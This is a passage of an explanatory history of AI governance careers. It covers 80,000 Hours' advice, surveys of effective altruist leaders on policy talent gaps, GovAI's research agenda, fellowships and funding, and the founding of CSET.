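One of 80,000 Hours' reasons was that companies have fewer senior people than the government, so each of them probably has more influence over AI. This comparison favours companies less than it seems to, because most of the government's thousands of senior officials will never deal with AI. If about 20 offices make the important decisions, as 80,000 Hours assumed elsewhere in the article, the person running one of them might have as much influence as a senior employee at an AI company. The real disadvantage of government is that those offices are hard to get into.

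Few readers would have had a choice between a company and government. Todd's review of the path expected policy positions to absorb hundreds of people, more than a handful of companies could have hired for policy work in 2019. The advice to prefer a company was useful to the strongest candidates, but the case for government had to apply to everyone else.

80,000 Hours later became more hesitant about the AI companies. In its 2024 update, it reported that even experts with similar views of the risks disagreed about whether to work for them. It saw a real danger that most jobs there would speed up AI before adequate safety measures existed. It considered jobs in safety research and security, and some in governance, much more likely to be beneficial.

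It also described the industry's efforts to resist regulation. Someone on a company's policy team might therefore have to argue against the kind of rule they had hoped to promote, while an official in Washington would have more freedom to support it.

### How much depended on the 10% figure?

The ranking probably depended very little on the 10% estimate. AI policy was already first in 2018, before Bowerman's article came out, and 80,000 Hours didn't mention the odds of promotion when it moved the path back to first in 2024. Arden's account also suggests that detailed estimates had little effect on the order, though it describes a later period. 80,000 Hours also said it aimed most of its effort at people with perhaps a 5% or better chance of entering a priority path, so it was willing to encourage people whose chances were low.

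An individual has more reason to care about the figure. The table below uses the same illustrative values as before, with a senior official doing 100 units of good and anyone else doing 1.

| Chance of reaching a senior post | Entrants needed for 20 senior officials | Average good per entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20.8 units |
| 10% | 200 | 10.9 units |
| 5% | 400 | 6.0 units |
| 2% | 1,000 | 3.0 units |

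A lower chance means that the field needs more people, but also that each of them can expect to achieve less. A recruiter who looked only at the middle column might see poor odds as a reason to recruit harder. The last column is more useful to someone deciding whether to apply, who can compare it with their other options.

Suppose they could also take a safer job, such as technical research, that would reliably do 6 units of good. Government would be clearly better if their chance of reaching a senior post were 10%, and about equal at 5%. At 2%, the safer job would be better, even if AI policy is first on the list.

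## Did surveys of effective altruist leaders show a shortage of policy people?

80,000 Hours chose its first priority paths partly by asking senior people in the movement what they lacked. It published their answers in 2017 and 2018, and a similar survey followed in 2019. In all three surveys, government and policy expertise came first among the skills that respondents thought effective altruism as a whole would need. Far fewer respondents thought their own organisation needed it.

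### Three surveys with the same result

Most of the 2017 respondents were at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland, California. 80,000 Hours wanted at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who identified strongly with effective altruism, so it also emailed groups that hadn't attended. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports that 38 people replied and six didn't. A few of the respondents had no affiliation, and the rest came from 17 named organisations, including FHI, Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell.

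Respondents chose from a list of skills twice, once for their own organisation and once for the whole movement. In 2018 they could pick up to six each time, and 80,000 Hours told them to think about the next five years. It published the results in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Gertler reported on the third survey, which used the same question, in *EA Leaders Forum* (2019). The 2019 percentages below come from Rethink Charity, which ran a separate survey of the movement's members that year.

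| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 38 of 44 | 37 of 55 | 33 of 56 |
| Policy experts, as a need of the whole movement | 23 mentions | 23 mentions | 12.9% of all answers |
| Second choice for the whole movement | Good judgement and wide knowledge, 21 | Operations, 21 | Management, 12.3% |
| Policy experts, as a need of the respondent's own organisation | 6 mentions | 7 mentions | Not in the top three |

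The 23 mentions in 2018 also work out at 12.9% of the answers about the whole movement, so opinion had barely changed by 2019.

Policy's lead was small, though. In both 2017 and 2018, three of the respondents worked for 80,000 Hours itself. If all three chose policy in 2018, the other respondents mentioned it only 20 times, and operations may have come first among them. The counts also don't measure how strongly anyone felt. A skill that everyone considered their sixth priority would have ranked above one that half of them considered essential. The surveys are good evidence that many leaders saw a need for policy people, but weaker evidence that this was the movement's greatest need.

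80,000 Hours said the similar results in 2018 gave it more confidence in those of 2017. They do suggest that the 2017 answers weren't a fluke. But most of the same organisations took part both times, and respondents could have read the earlier results, so the 2018 answers may not reflect any new evidence about whether those opinions were correct.

### A need without vacancies

In 2018, leaders mentioned policy experts 23 times as a need for the movement and 7 times as a need for their own organisations. Operations staff, who handle things like budgets, hiring and events, had 21 and 20 mentions. Leaders who thought the movement needed operations staff generally wanted to hire them.

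80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether respondents wanted people to join governments, work on policy for organisations outside the movement, or found new policy organisations. A reader with a background in government asked about this in the comments on *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), the forum post that announced the results. Julia Wise, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought existing effective altruist organisations didn't want to hire policy experts but would very much like to see people with an effective altruist approach in government.

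This was Wise's interpretation, and seven respondents had said that their own organisations needed such experts. But it fits the sample, which consisted mostly of research groups, charity evaluators and organisations that promoted effective altruism. It included no government departments or Washington think tanks. The low figure may also reflect the lack of policy proposals, since organisations with nothing to promote have little need for lobbyists.

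One respondent in 2017 asked 80,000 Hours to send them more aspiring policy people to coach or assist directly. That would have been useful to a politics graduate, but the respondent wasn't offering a job. Someone who acted on the survey results would mostly have had to apply to employers who had never heard of the survey and weren't looking for effective altruists.

### How much was a security official worth?

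In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked leaders how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to immediately add a person to the community who could succeed in one of its priority paths. It asked about five of these paths, including working on AI as a senior US security official. Only 18 people answered, the fewest for any question in the survey.

| Person able to get a job as | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
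|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy researcher | $190,000 | $1.43 million | $3.95 million | $10 million |
| Senior US security staffer working on AI | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $11.83 million | $21.5 million |
| Technical AI safety researcher | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $3.29 million | $8.2 million |
| Policy researcher on catastrophic biological risks | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1.6 million | $3.8 million |
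| China specialist (about to start a master's there) | $70,000 | $1 million | $2.13 million | $5.9 million |

The security staffer's row has no label in the online table, but the other four rows follow the order of the question, where this person was listed second.

The mean value given for the staffer was 3.6 times that for a technical safety researcher, but the medians were the same, because a few answers were very high. Eighteen answers with a mean of $11.83 million total about $213 million. The lowest nine can't have been above the median of $2.5 million each, so they total at most $22.5 million. The other nine therefore make up at least $190 million, or about 89% of the total.

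A single respondent could account for much of that. If one had answered $100 million, for example, the other 17 would have averaged about $6.6 million. 80,000 Hours kept individual answers private, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical respondent thought, and it gives no reason to prefer government to technical research. The mean makes sense if each of the 18 respondents is equally likely to be right, since even a small chance that a staffer is worth $100 million matters a lot. But it gives a careless guess as much weight as a careful one, and a careless guess can be wrong by tens of millions of dollars.

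The answers also depended on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have imagined it cutting that year's grants for effective altruism and the long-term future, while others may have thought of its "last dollar", which might pay for global health work thirty years later. If two people agreed that a staffer would do as much good as $1 million of that year's grants, but one assumed the money would come from spending a tenth as effective, that person should answer $10 million. 80,000 Hours called the results difficult to interpret for this reason, though it thought they showed that leaders would pay a lot for such people.

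The figures are also for people who could already get the job. 80,000 Hours assumed that a typical entrant had a 10% chance of promotion. At those odds, the median answer implies a value of at most $250,000 for a new graduate, plus whatever good they did in lesser jobs. A technical researcher with a better chance of reaching the level in the question would be worth more, even though the medians are equal.

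### How many people already had policy experience?

The leaders' answers describe demand for policy people. The best figures on supply come from the 2019 EA Survey, which was open to the whole movement. Rethink Charity asked respondents to list the areas in which they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Of the 1,206 people who answered, 118 (9.8%) listed government and policy.

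| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 27.2% |
| Management | 17.7% |
| Maths and statistics | 16.7% |
| Operations | 10.9% |
| Government and policy | 9.8% |
| Machine learning | 8.5% |
| Technical AI safety | 1% |

Policy experience, which leaders most often wanted for the movement, was fairly uncommon among members. Software development was the most common skill, but in 2018 only two leaders thought the movement needed more developers. Rethink Charity concluded that members seemed to have too little policy experience relative to the leaders' priorities.

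The comparison is rough, as Rethink Charity acknowledged. The share of leaders who mention a skill isn't the share of members who ought to have it. Machine learning experience was slightly scarcer than policy experience. Leaders mentioned machine learning nearly as often as policy in 2018 (19 times, against 23), but only about half as often in 2019. Technical AI safety experience was far scarcer, and only 13 people had it. Someone who wanted to fill the rarest role would have had a better case for technical research than for policy.

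The 118 people may not have been much use for AI policy either. They could have worked on anything from foreign aid to local transport, and many weren't American. The share with government and policy experience was highest in Australia, at 14.5%. Even if all 118 had moved into US AI policy, they would have been fewer than the roughly 200 entrants 80,000 Hours wanted, although the survey reached only part of the movement.

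Rethink Charity also compared people who had worked at effective altruist organisations with people who wanted to. Those who wanted to were more likely to have policy experience, which suggested an oversupply of policy people for these jobs. This supports Wise's explanation. The movement could have too few policy experts for government and still have more than its own organisations would hire.

### What the leaders' answers leave open

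None of the three surveys had an option for AI governance. "Government and policy experts" could include people who work on pandemics, farm animals or foreign aid. In 2017, 80,000 Hours also asked which problems deserved more attention from the movement, beyond those its donation funds already covered. The largest group of answers, with seven mentions, was about politics, collective decision-making and coordination, so some leaders who ticked "policy" may have been thinking about better government in general.

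80,000 Hours also expected that many respondents had answered difficult questions quickly and from the gut. In 2017, several people answered one of the trickier questions with 1/*x* instead of *x*. Choosing skills from a list is much easier, so the policy result is probably more reliable than the dollar figures, though it was still only an impression. A commenter on the 2018 results doubted that managers knew what their fields would need in a few years and thought 80,000 Hours could judge this better itself. 80,000 Hours replied that the survey was only one piece of data among all its research.

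Jacy Reese, who took the 2017 survey and worked at an organisation concerned with both animal welfare and the long term, objected to the choice of respondents. In a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement, Reese counted 14 people from organisations that worked on effective altruism itself, 12.5 from far-future organisations, 3 from poverty groups and 1.5 from animal groups. The halves are for an organisation that worked on both the far future and animals. Reese thought it was misleading to present this as a survey of the movement's leaders, particularly on which causes mattered most.

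80,000 Hours answered that it had looked for organisations that helped found the movement, or whose founders or current leaders identified with it. The Against Malaria Foundation didn't meet that definition, although many effective altruists donated to it. In 2018, 80,000 Hours tested the effect of its choices by giving each organisation a single vote. Its conclusions did not change substantially, but this test couldn't correct for organisations it had left out. The complaint came up again in 2019, when staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism drew up the list of invitees and acknowledged that it leaned towards longtermists.

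The lean matters less for a reader who already wants to work on AI, since people concerned with the long-term future had thought more about what that work required. It matters more for someone who took "effective altruism as a whole" to mean the view of the whole movement, because in a 2017 survey of 1,450 members, 41% had named poverty as their top priority.

### The trouble with "talent gaps"

80,000 Hours had popularised the phrase "talent gap" with *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). In the 2018 survey, organisations rated how much a lack of talent held them back at 2.8 out of 4, and a lack of money at 1.5. Asked what donation would make up for losing a recent recruit for three years, leaders gave a median of $3 million for a senior person and $450,000 for a junior one.

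Some readers concluded that jobs were waiting for them, but commenters on the 2018 results disagreed. One, who hired for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, said it had more strong applicants than it could afford to employ or had the capacity to manage. Another thought it was "outright dangerous" to base career decisions on the survey answers if they reflected the needs of a few organisations with a few dozen openings a year. 80,000 Hours replied that the question about the whole movement covered the best jobs anywhere in the world. It thought respondents had understood this, because their top answer was policy experts.

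Another commenter explained how a glut of applicants can reduce the value of adding one more. Suppose the best candidate for a job would produce $500,000 of value a year and the runner-up $400,000. If the runner-up does something equally useful elsewhere, the best candidate's arrival adds nearly the full $500,000. If the runner-up ends up unemployed, it adds only $100,000. The commenter had once assumed that the runner-up would find equally useful work, but now thought that unemployment or a return to an ordinary job was more likely than not.

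This argument applies differently to government. The runner-up for a post in a federal agency usually isn't an effective altruist, so an effective altruist who takes the post isn't displacing another. The value of taking it depends on how much better they would do the job than the runner-up, which nobody had measured.

*Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), a follow-up from 80,000 Hours, put hiring at 30 to 50 people over the previous year. 80,000 Hours later estimated that 20 to 40 positions opened each year. In the 2019 EA Survey, 607 people had applied for such jobs or planned to pursue them but had not yet had one, or 15 to 30 for every opening.

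In November 2018, 80,000 Hours tried to clear up the confusion in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. It said that problem areas usually lacked people with specific skills rather than talent in general. For AI, its examples included people who understood the issue, were dedicated to it, and had enough policy expertise and career capital for influential government jobs. A recent graduate would need years to fit that description. 80,000 Hours added that a shortage doesn't make a job easy to get. If an ordinary employer accepts 1–10% of applicants, one that accepts three times that share still rejects at least 70%.

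The clarification didn't reach everyone. In March 2019, Richard Ngo called "talent-constrained" a "very misleading phrase" in *The career and the community*. He thought it had left talented people, especially recent graduates, disillusioned when they couldn't find jobs in the movement. The next month, 80,000 Hours added a note to the top of the 2015 article and both surveys, acknowledging the confusion and warning that the pages might mislead people who didn't also read the clarification.

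A second correction, in May, concerned the value of recent hires. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, 80,000 Hours said most leaders had spent only a couple of minutes on the question and had probably made mistakes that inflated the figures. It advised people not to rely on the figures when choosing a career.

It also gave an example of how an organisation can be desperate for staff while rejecting good applicants. If managing a new employee takes $100,000 of a senior person's time each year, a candidate who produces $150,000 of value is worth a net $50,000, and one who produces $110,000 is worth $10,000. The first candidate produces 36% more, so a modest difference in output makes them worth five times as much to the organisation.

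The May correction didn't mention the security staffer. Some of its criticisms don't apply to the question about that role, because 80,000 Hours had asked what a donor should pay, not what an employer would want in compensation. But its criticism about speed probably does apply, because the same leaders answered both questions in the same sitting.

The claim of a talent shortage held up better for policy than for most careers. *A naive analysis on if EA is talent constrained*, a sceptical post from 2020, looked for positions that organisations really couldn't fill and found very few. A reply from 80,000 Hours argued that hundreds of people could take jobs in government, academia and similar institutions without the movement raising more money. The author still wanted more evidence for most of 80,000 Hours' claims but accepted that US AI policy had a real shortage, because the Defense Department's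 new AI centre was reportedly looking to hire up to 200 people. This was evidence of vacancies, which the leaders' surveys didn't provide, but the jobs weren't necessarily in policy.

### Surveys since 2023

For a 2023 meeting of effective altruist leaders, Justen, Base and Li surveyed 54 AI safety experts, of whom 19 replied. When asked which groups should receive more outreach, respondents ranked information security experts first. Those who worked on governance ranked current policymakers second, while those who did technical work ranked them tied for third with machine learning academics. Each group had only 11 people, and three people belonged to both, so the difference may mean little. Justen and colleagues also cautioned that they had surveyed experts whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism already knew.

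The demand for current policymakers contrasts with the advice of Brundage and Todd, who had mostly written for people who weren't in government yet. By 2023, governments were already drafting rules, so there was less time to wait for a graduate to be promoted.

For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Clarke (2023) instead interviewed a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. This is closer to evidence of vacancies, but Clarke warned that an organisation's interest in a certain kind of person didn't mean it would soon advertise a job. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023), published that December, described the kinds of people Open Philanthropy hoped would enter the field. Open Philanthropy was also offering money for graduate study, career changes and unpaid internships.

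In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at the leaders' meeting rated how valuable it would be to recruit for different skills, on a scale from 1 to 7. Government and policy expertise was still among the highest rated, along with leadership, management and media skills, and respondents disagreed about it less than about most others. The median respondent thought outreach to current policymakers was five times as valuable as outreach to top universities. The organisers had chosen many of the attendees for their work on communications and funding, which may have affected the results. Respondents had 30 minutes this time, but some said they might have answered differently with more time to think.

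Rethink Priorities also tried to fix the question about the value of recruits by asking how much better the first choice for a job was than the second. The average answer was about $89,000 for a junior post and $455,000 for a senior one. The 2018 averages were $1.05 million and $7.4 million, but respondents were then valuing the loss of a recruit for three years, with no allowance for hiring a replacement. Nobody seems to have asked the revised question about government jobs.

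The most recent review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), found surprisingly little up-to-date public information on what governance organisations want. Some unpublished data pointed to a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy skills. The review counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few left places unfilled, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

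## What did GovAI add to the career path?

In 2017, someone who wanted to research AI policy had trouble finding a supervisor or a question that one person could study. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) provided some supervision and some suitable questions. GovAI says it succeeded two earlier groups, one that began at Yale in 2016 and another at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, called for urgent research on a "grand strategy" for AI in a talk at a 2017 effective altruism conference in Boston.

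Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018 as part of FHI, with Carrick Flynn as assistant director. It was small. That year Dafoe said in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* that "almost a dozen" people were involved, but GovAI counted only five full-time researchers in its first annual report. GovAI said it had started calling itself a "Center" partly to signal how much it planned to grow.

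### A list of questions

Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in August 2018, 13 months after the first draft. The version Flynn quoted in 2017 divided the field into four clusters, but the published one has three: the technical landscape, AI politics and "AI ideal governance", the study of what laws, norms and institutions people would build if they could cooperate. The draft's fourth cluster, crafting the actual policies, no longer had its own heading.

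To explain what the research was for, Dafoe imagines a leading AI laboratory that realises it could, with a major effort, build systems with new superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in cyber operations, persuasion or military strategy. The laboratory doesn't know which abilities will come first or how to make the systems safe. Governance researchers were meant to work out in advance what to advise the laboratory, governments and the public.

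Each cluster contains dozens of questions, such as these:

- **Technical landscape:** Could outsiders tell whether an AI system was safe, as they would need to do to check that a country was keeping an agreement?
- **AI politics:** What could start an international race to build advanced AI, and what could prevent or end one?
- **Ideal governance:** How could an international arrangement assure powerful countries and companies that it served their interests?

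These are still large questions, but Dafoe broke some of them down further. For example, the agenda lists several ways that AI could improve in a sudden jump. One is that progress needs several inputs and the scarcest one holds back the rest. A footnote writes this as

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose AI progress requires good algorithms, enough data and enough computing power. If only the algorithm is missing, there is no progress until someone finds it, and then progress jumps. If only the computing power is in place, there is an "overhang" of computing power, which makes no difference until algorithms and data catch up. A newcomer could study how much spare computing power exists without first settling how advanced AI will arrive. Flynn had thought very few people could do this kind of disentangling.

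Dafoe gave newcomers more encouraging advice than Flynn, who had told most of them to build career capital until the research advanced. Dafoe told them to look for questions that were important, neglected, suited to their skills and possible to study in isolation. The simplest rule, he wrote, was to begin with the questions that "most grab you, and start furiously working".

The agenda was less help to someone who didn't know which question to choose. It runs to more than 50 pages, and Dafoe warned that it could feel like a "firehose". He gave no strong advice on what to prioritise because he thought people should specialise in different things. He was willing to advise individuals, but readers with no connection to Oxford might have struggled to get that advice. He also expected that it would take several months to get up to speed.

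GovAI researchers soon produced work on many of these subjects. In its report for 2019, GovAI described a survey of 2,000 Americans' views on AI, a study of international technical standards, and Jade Leung's doctoral thesis on how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography had changed as each matured. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe studied whether greater investment in a conflict helps the attacker or the defender. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment helped attackers when both sides spent little and defenders when both spent a lot.

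It is hard to say how much of this work the agenda inspired, since it partly described what people at GovAI were already doing. The agenda's footnotes cite the paper on attack and defence, for example. GovAI's claim that the agenda "helped define and shape" the field is plausible, but GovAI is not a neutral source.

GovAI also developed at least one concrete proposal, the "windfall clause", which Flynn co-wrote. An AI company would promise in advance to give away a substantial part of its profits if AI brought it an extremely large share of the world economy. The clause didn't need a new law, but it would take effect only in an extreme case and didn't help a congressional staffer looking for something to put in a bill.

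### What was the research supposed to achieve?

In 2020, Dafoe argued that most of the value of AI governance research doesn't come from the papers. In his model, research first produces "assets", which later help a company executive, general or head of state make an important decision. These assets include papers that answer specific questions, but also the researcher's expertise, reputation and contacts, and the junior colleagues they have trained.

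Dafoe compared two ways of valuing research. In the "product model", a funder pays for a written answer, much as it might fund COVID-19 vaccine research to get a vaccine. In the "field-building model", the funder mostly pays for a larger and more capable group of experts. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the paper. He thought the research product mattered more in technical AI safety, but still accounted for less than half of the value.

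This made it reasonable to train researchers before anyone had policies to recommend. A fellow might spend three months on a paper about export controls that no official ever reads. That time would be wasted under the product model, but under Dafoe's the fellow might still have learned enough to advise someone in government five years later. Dafoe still thought researchers should try to write good papers, because that was how they gained their expertise and reputation.

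How broad the field should be depended on what people expected from AI. If a single system might quickly become far more capable than people, Dafoe thought it made sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. He also took seriously the possibility that AI would change society more in the way electricity did. It could shift military power, increase inequality or make surveillance cheaper, even if nobody misused it or caused an accident. In that case the field would need economists, lawyers and experts in international security, with close links to ordinary policymaking. Dafoe favoured preparing for both possibilities, which made room for people who would never work at an AI laboratory.

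The 80% figure was a rough personal estimate. It suited an organisation that trained people, but it made success harder to measure. Papers are easy to count, whereas it may take ten years to learn whether a former fellow gave good advice at an important moment. Prestige is also risky, because officials might trust an expert from Oxford whose views turn out to be wrong.

Experts also eventually need something to recommend. Dafoe acknowledged that written answers would matter more as particular problems became urgent. That had happened by 2024, when Garfinkel, by then GovAI's director, wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* that governments and companies felt pressure to act but that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". GovAI had spent years preparing for this, and its staff were advising the British and American governments. So Dafoe's approach seems to have worked better at giving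 experts access to officials than at producing finished proposals.

### Five places for 250 applicants

GovAI started a fellowship in 2019 and accepted five of more than 250 applicants, or fewer than 2%. In 2020, it accepted seven, around 5% of applicants. Intake then rose to 12 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 37 in 2024.

Fellows in the 2023 summer programme spent three months in Oxford on a research project, with a mentor and a stipend that covered travel and living costs. That is about 500 hours of full-time work, the upper end of the test that Beckstead had suggested in Brundage's guide. The mentor could tell a fellow that a question was too vague or that another researcher had already answered it, whereas Beckstead's readers would mostly have worked alone. The stipend also made the test possible for people without savings.

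GovAI's fellowship produced 12 fellows in its first two years, far fewer than the roughly 200 entrants 80,000 Hours wanted in American government, and it was designed for researchers rather than future officials. Its value to the field depended partly on whether some fellows later trained others. One winter fellow, Lennart Heim, joined with limited experience and became a staff researcher whose advice policymakers regularly sought. GovAI chose to highlight him, so his career doesn't show what happened to a typical fellow.

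GovAI also needed senior people to supervise junior ones, and found some by inviting established academics to visit. In 2019 its visitors included the economist Anton Korinek and the political scientists Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager. Barnhart and Trager returned in 2020 as visiting senior researchers, and all three were on the core team when GovAI relaunched as an independent organisation. Visiting gave mid-career people, whom the first career guides had mostly neglected, a way into the field, though it was open to professors more than to civil servants.

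GovAI had seven core researchers in 2019 and nine in 2020. It also worked with a larger group of affiliates and collaborators employed elsewhere, 16 in 2019 and 21 in 2020. Some were at OpenAI or DeepMind, and others at CSET, the Washington think tank, so a newcomer in Oxford could meet people from several possible employers. In early 2023 GovAI tried an eight-week course on AI for current and future US policy staff, who could learn the subject without becoming researchers.

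Entering the field could still require large sacrifices. Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's annual report for 2021 that many people had retrained, moved across the world, dropped promising projects or left better-paid careers. A three-month fellowship let people find out whether they liked the work before making all of those sacrifices.

### Who paid for it

According to the EA Forum's entry on GovAI, by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given the centre nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. On these figures, Open Philanthropy provided about four-fifths of the total.

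Open Philanthropy's share consisted of two grants totaling $2,987,600. In 2020, it recommended $450,000 to support visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. The second grant, from December 2021, was for $2,537,600 over two years. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building* describes the second grant's purpose as research and a "talent pipeline" for people who wanted to enter the field.

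These totals understate what the work cost, because GovAI spent its first three years inside FHI, and Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018 for the whole institute. GovAI also had other funders, including the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

GovAI's heavy reliance on one funder was a risk for anyone building a career there. If Open Philanthropy had lost interest in AI governance, the fellowships and many of the research jobs might have ended at the same time. GovAI said in its 2023 report that it wanted a wider range of supporters, but it also said it expected a new Open Philanthropy commitment to cover most of its expenses for the next two years.

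### A director at DeepMind

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford told GovAI that he couldn't hold both jobs, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his university post, so GovAI decided to become an independent nonprofit. It had already considered this, because a nonprofit would have less administration than a university and most of GovAI's members worked outside Oxford. After the move, it had more freedom to hire, raise funds and start programmes.

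Under the announced plan, Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum saw this as a severe conflict of interest, because DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and AI regulation could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda covered when governments should step in and what tools they could use to control AI companies. The commenter asked how having a DeepMind employee as a leader would influence that research, including what GovAI avoided studying. The commenter later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was legally obliged to maximise its share price, but stood by the main argument.

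GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It hadn't settled its rules yet, but expected to have a board on which neither industry, government nor academia had a majority. People with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions. For example, if GovAI published a ranking of how responsibly AI companies behaved, Dafoe wouldn't be allowed to take part in assessing DeepMind.

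By the time GovAI relaunched, Dafoe had a smaller role than the announcement had suggested. Garfinkel led the organisation as acting director. As president, Dafoe advised GovAI and collaborated on research while running DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance. He also had one of the five seats on the advisory board. It is unclear whether the objection had anything to do with the change.

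GovAI said it did not currently accept funding from private companies. The commenter also wanted a rule against accepting it in future, because even the hope of a later donation could affect what researchers wrote. GovAI's *Governance* page, from 2024, says that it has never accepted donations from for-profit organisations and won't take any that it believes might compromise its independence. That is a good record, but the policy is weaker than the ban the commenter wanted, because it leaves GovAI to judge which donations would be a problem.

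When GovAI published its report for 2021, the same commenter asked a similar question about an unfamiliar donor. GovAI removed the name because the donor wanted to be anonymous. It said the donor was a nonprofit funded from outside the AI industry, which readers had to take on trust.

GovAI's later policy on conflicts of interest is stricter than its first reply. Under the policy, GovAI asks staff and affiliates to withdraw from decisions when they have a moderate or strong conflict, and to keep their opinions to themselves when the conflict is strong. This works well for a single decision, such as whether to publish a ranking. It does less about the choice of research topics, which a colleague's employer might influence without anyone making a formal decision.

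GovAI's later publications give some reason to think the worst fears were wrong. Its researchers helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, which considered requiring companies like DeepMind to get a licence for their most advanced models. However, a large company might not mind a licence that its smaller rivals would struggle to get. Another GovAI report argued that some highly capable future models might be too dangerous to release openly, a restriction that would also suit companies that keep their models private. Both arguments could be right regardless of who benefits, but the papers don't show whether GovAI's ties to the industry affected its work.

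Replacing Dafoe as GovAI's leader couldn't remove those ties to AI companies either. He had already written a paper with six DeepMind employees in 2020, on cooperation between AI systems. Much of the relevant expertise was inside the companies, and 80,000 Hours was advising people to work there.

### GovAI in 2026

In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page lists 60 people, compared with 25 in May 2024, although the two lists may count visiting researchers differently. Sixteen of the 60 are research scholars, who usually come for a year, and five are research managers. Dafoe is now only an affiliate, and none of the four board members works for an AI company. Open Philanthropy is still a major funder and recommended another $2.8 million in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025).

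GovAI's research is narrower than Dafoe's agenda. It concentrates on the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security. Most of it concerns how companies should develop AI responsibly, how governments can regulate it, what international coordination can achieve and who should have access to computing power. GovAI still supports some work on other subjects, such as unemployment and privacy.

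GovAI's training has also moved closer to government. In 2024 it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington, and one of its staff now runs a fellowship there.

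## What did the Center for Security and Emerging Technology add?

GovAI trained researchers in Oxford, but 80,000 Hours considered the US government the most important one for AI. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET studies how new technologies affect national and international security, and it began with AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community.

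Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET came to $11 million a year, about seven times what Farquhar estimated the field had spent on AI strategy in 2016. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant to date, according to *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an 80,000 Hours interview with one of CSET's founders. Wiblin also disclosed that CSET's biggest donor gave money to 80,000 Hours, so the organisation recommending these careers shared a funder with the think tank offering some of the jobs.

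### Paying for advice

In 2019, Open Philanthropy had no list of AI policies it wanted governments to adopt. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why it still wanted to spend so much in Washington. If AI kept improving quickly, people would ask governments to act more often, and a big funding decision or a new regulation could do a lot of good or harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee. But Open Philanthropy could pay for well-informed people to be nearby when officials had to make those decisions.

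CSET also thought that officials had a mistaken idea of security. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, that people in national security often care too much about having better technology than their rivals. A country can be far ahead and still have a terrible accident. It can also suffer from what Danzig called emergent effects, which come from a whole system rather than any one part of it. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of how countries had adapted to new technology. Toner told Wiblin a version of this story, though she wasn't sure it was accurate: once one army began boarding trains for the front, the others had to start too, and it became very hard to stop.

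Open Philanthropy worried that AI could have similar effects. Countries might race one another to build it, or one might strike first because it feared losing its weapons if it waited. A country that focused only on staying ahead could make both dangers worse. So Open Philanthropy hoped that CSET would give officials facts about AI, and that better-informed officials would worry more about accidents and races.

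Open Philanthropy's case also rested on Matheny himself. It asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him, off the record, and concluded they respected him. It also believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. He had worked in global health for many years and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing meat from cells. Open Philanthropy thought nobody else combined these interests with national security experience to the same degree.

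### The founding team

Most of Matheny's colleagues had more ordinary Washington backgrounds.

| Founder | First role at CSET | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | IARPA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | The CIA, as an expert on Chinese science and technology |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy | Open Philanthropy, then study in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate |
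| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | Consulting for government executives |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Research on cybersecurity and statecraft at Georgetown |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | The National Security Council, and chief judge of the military appeals court |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | The Pentagon, then Harvard's cybersecurity project |

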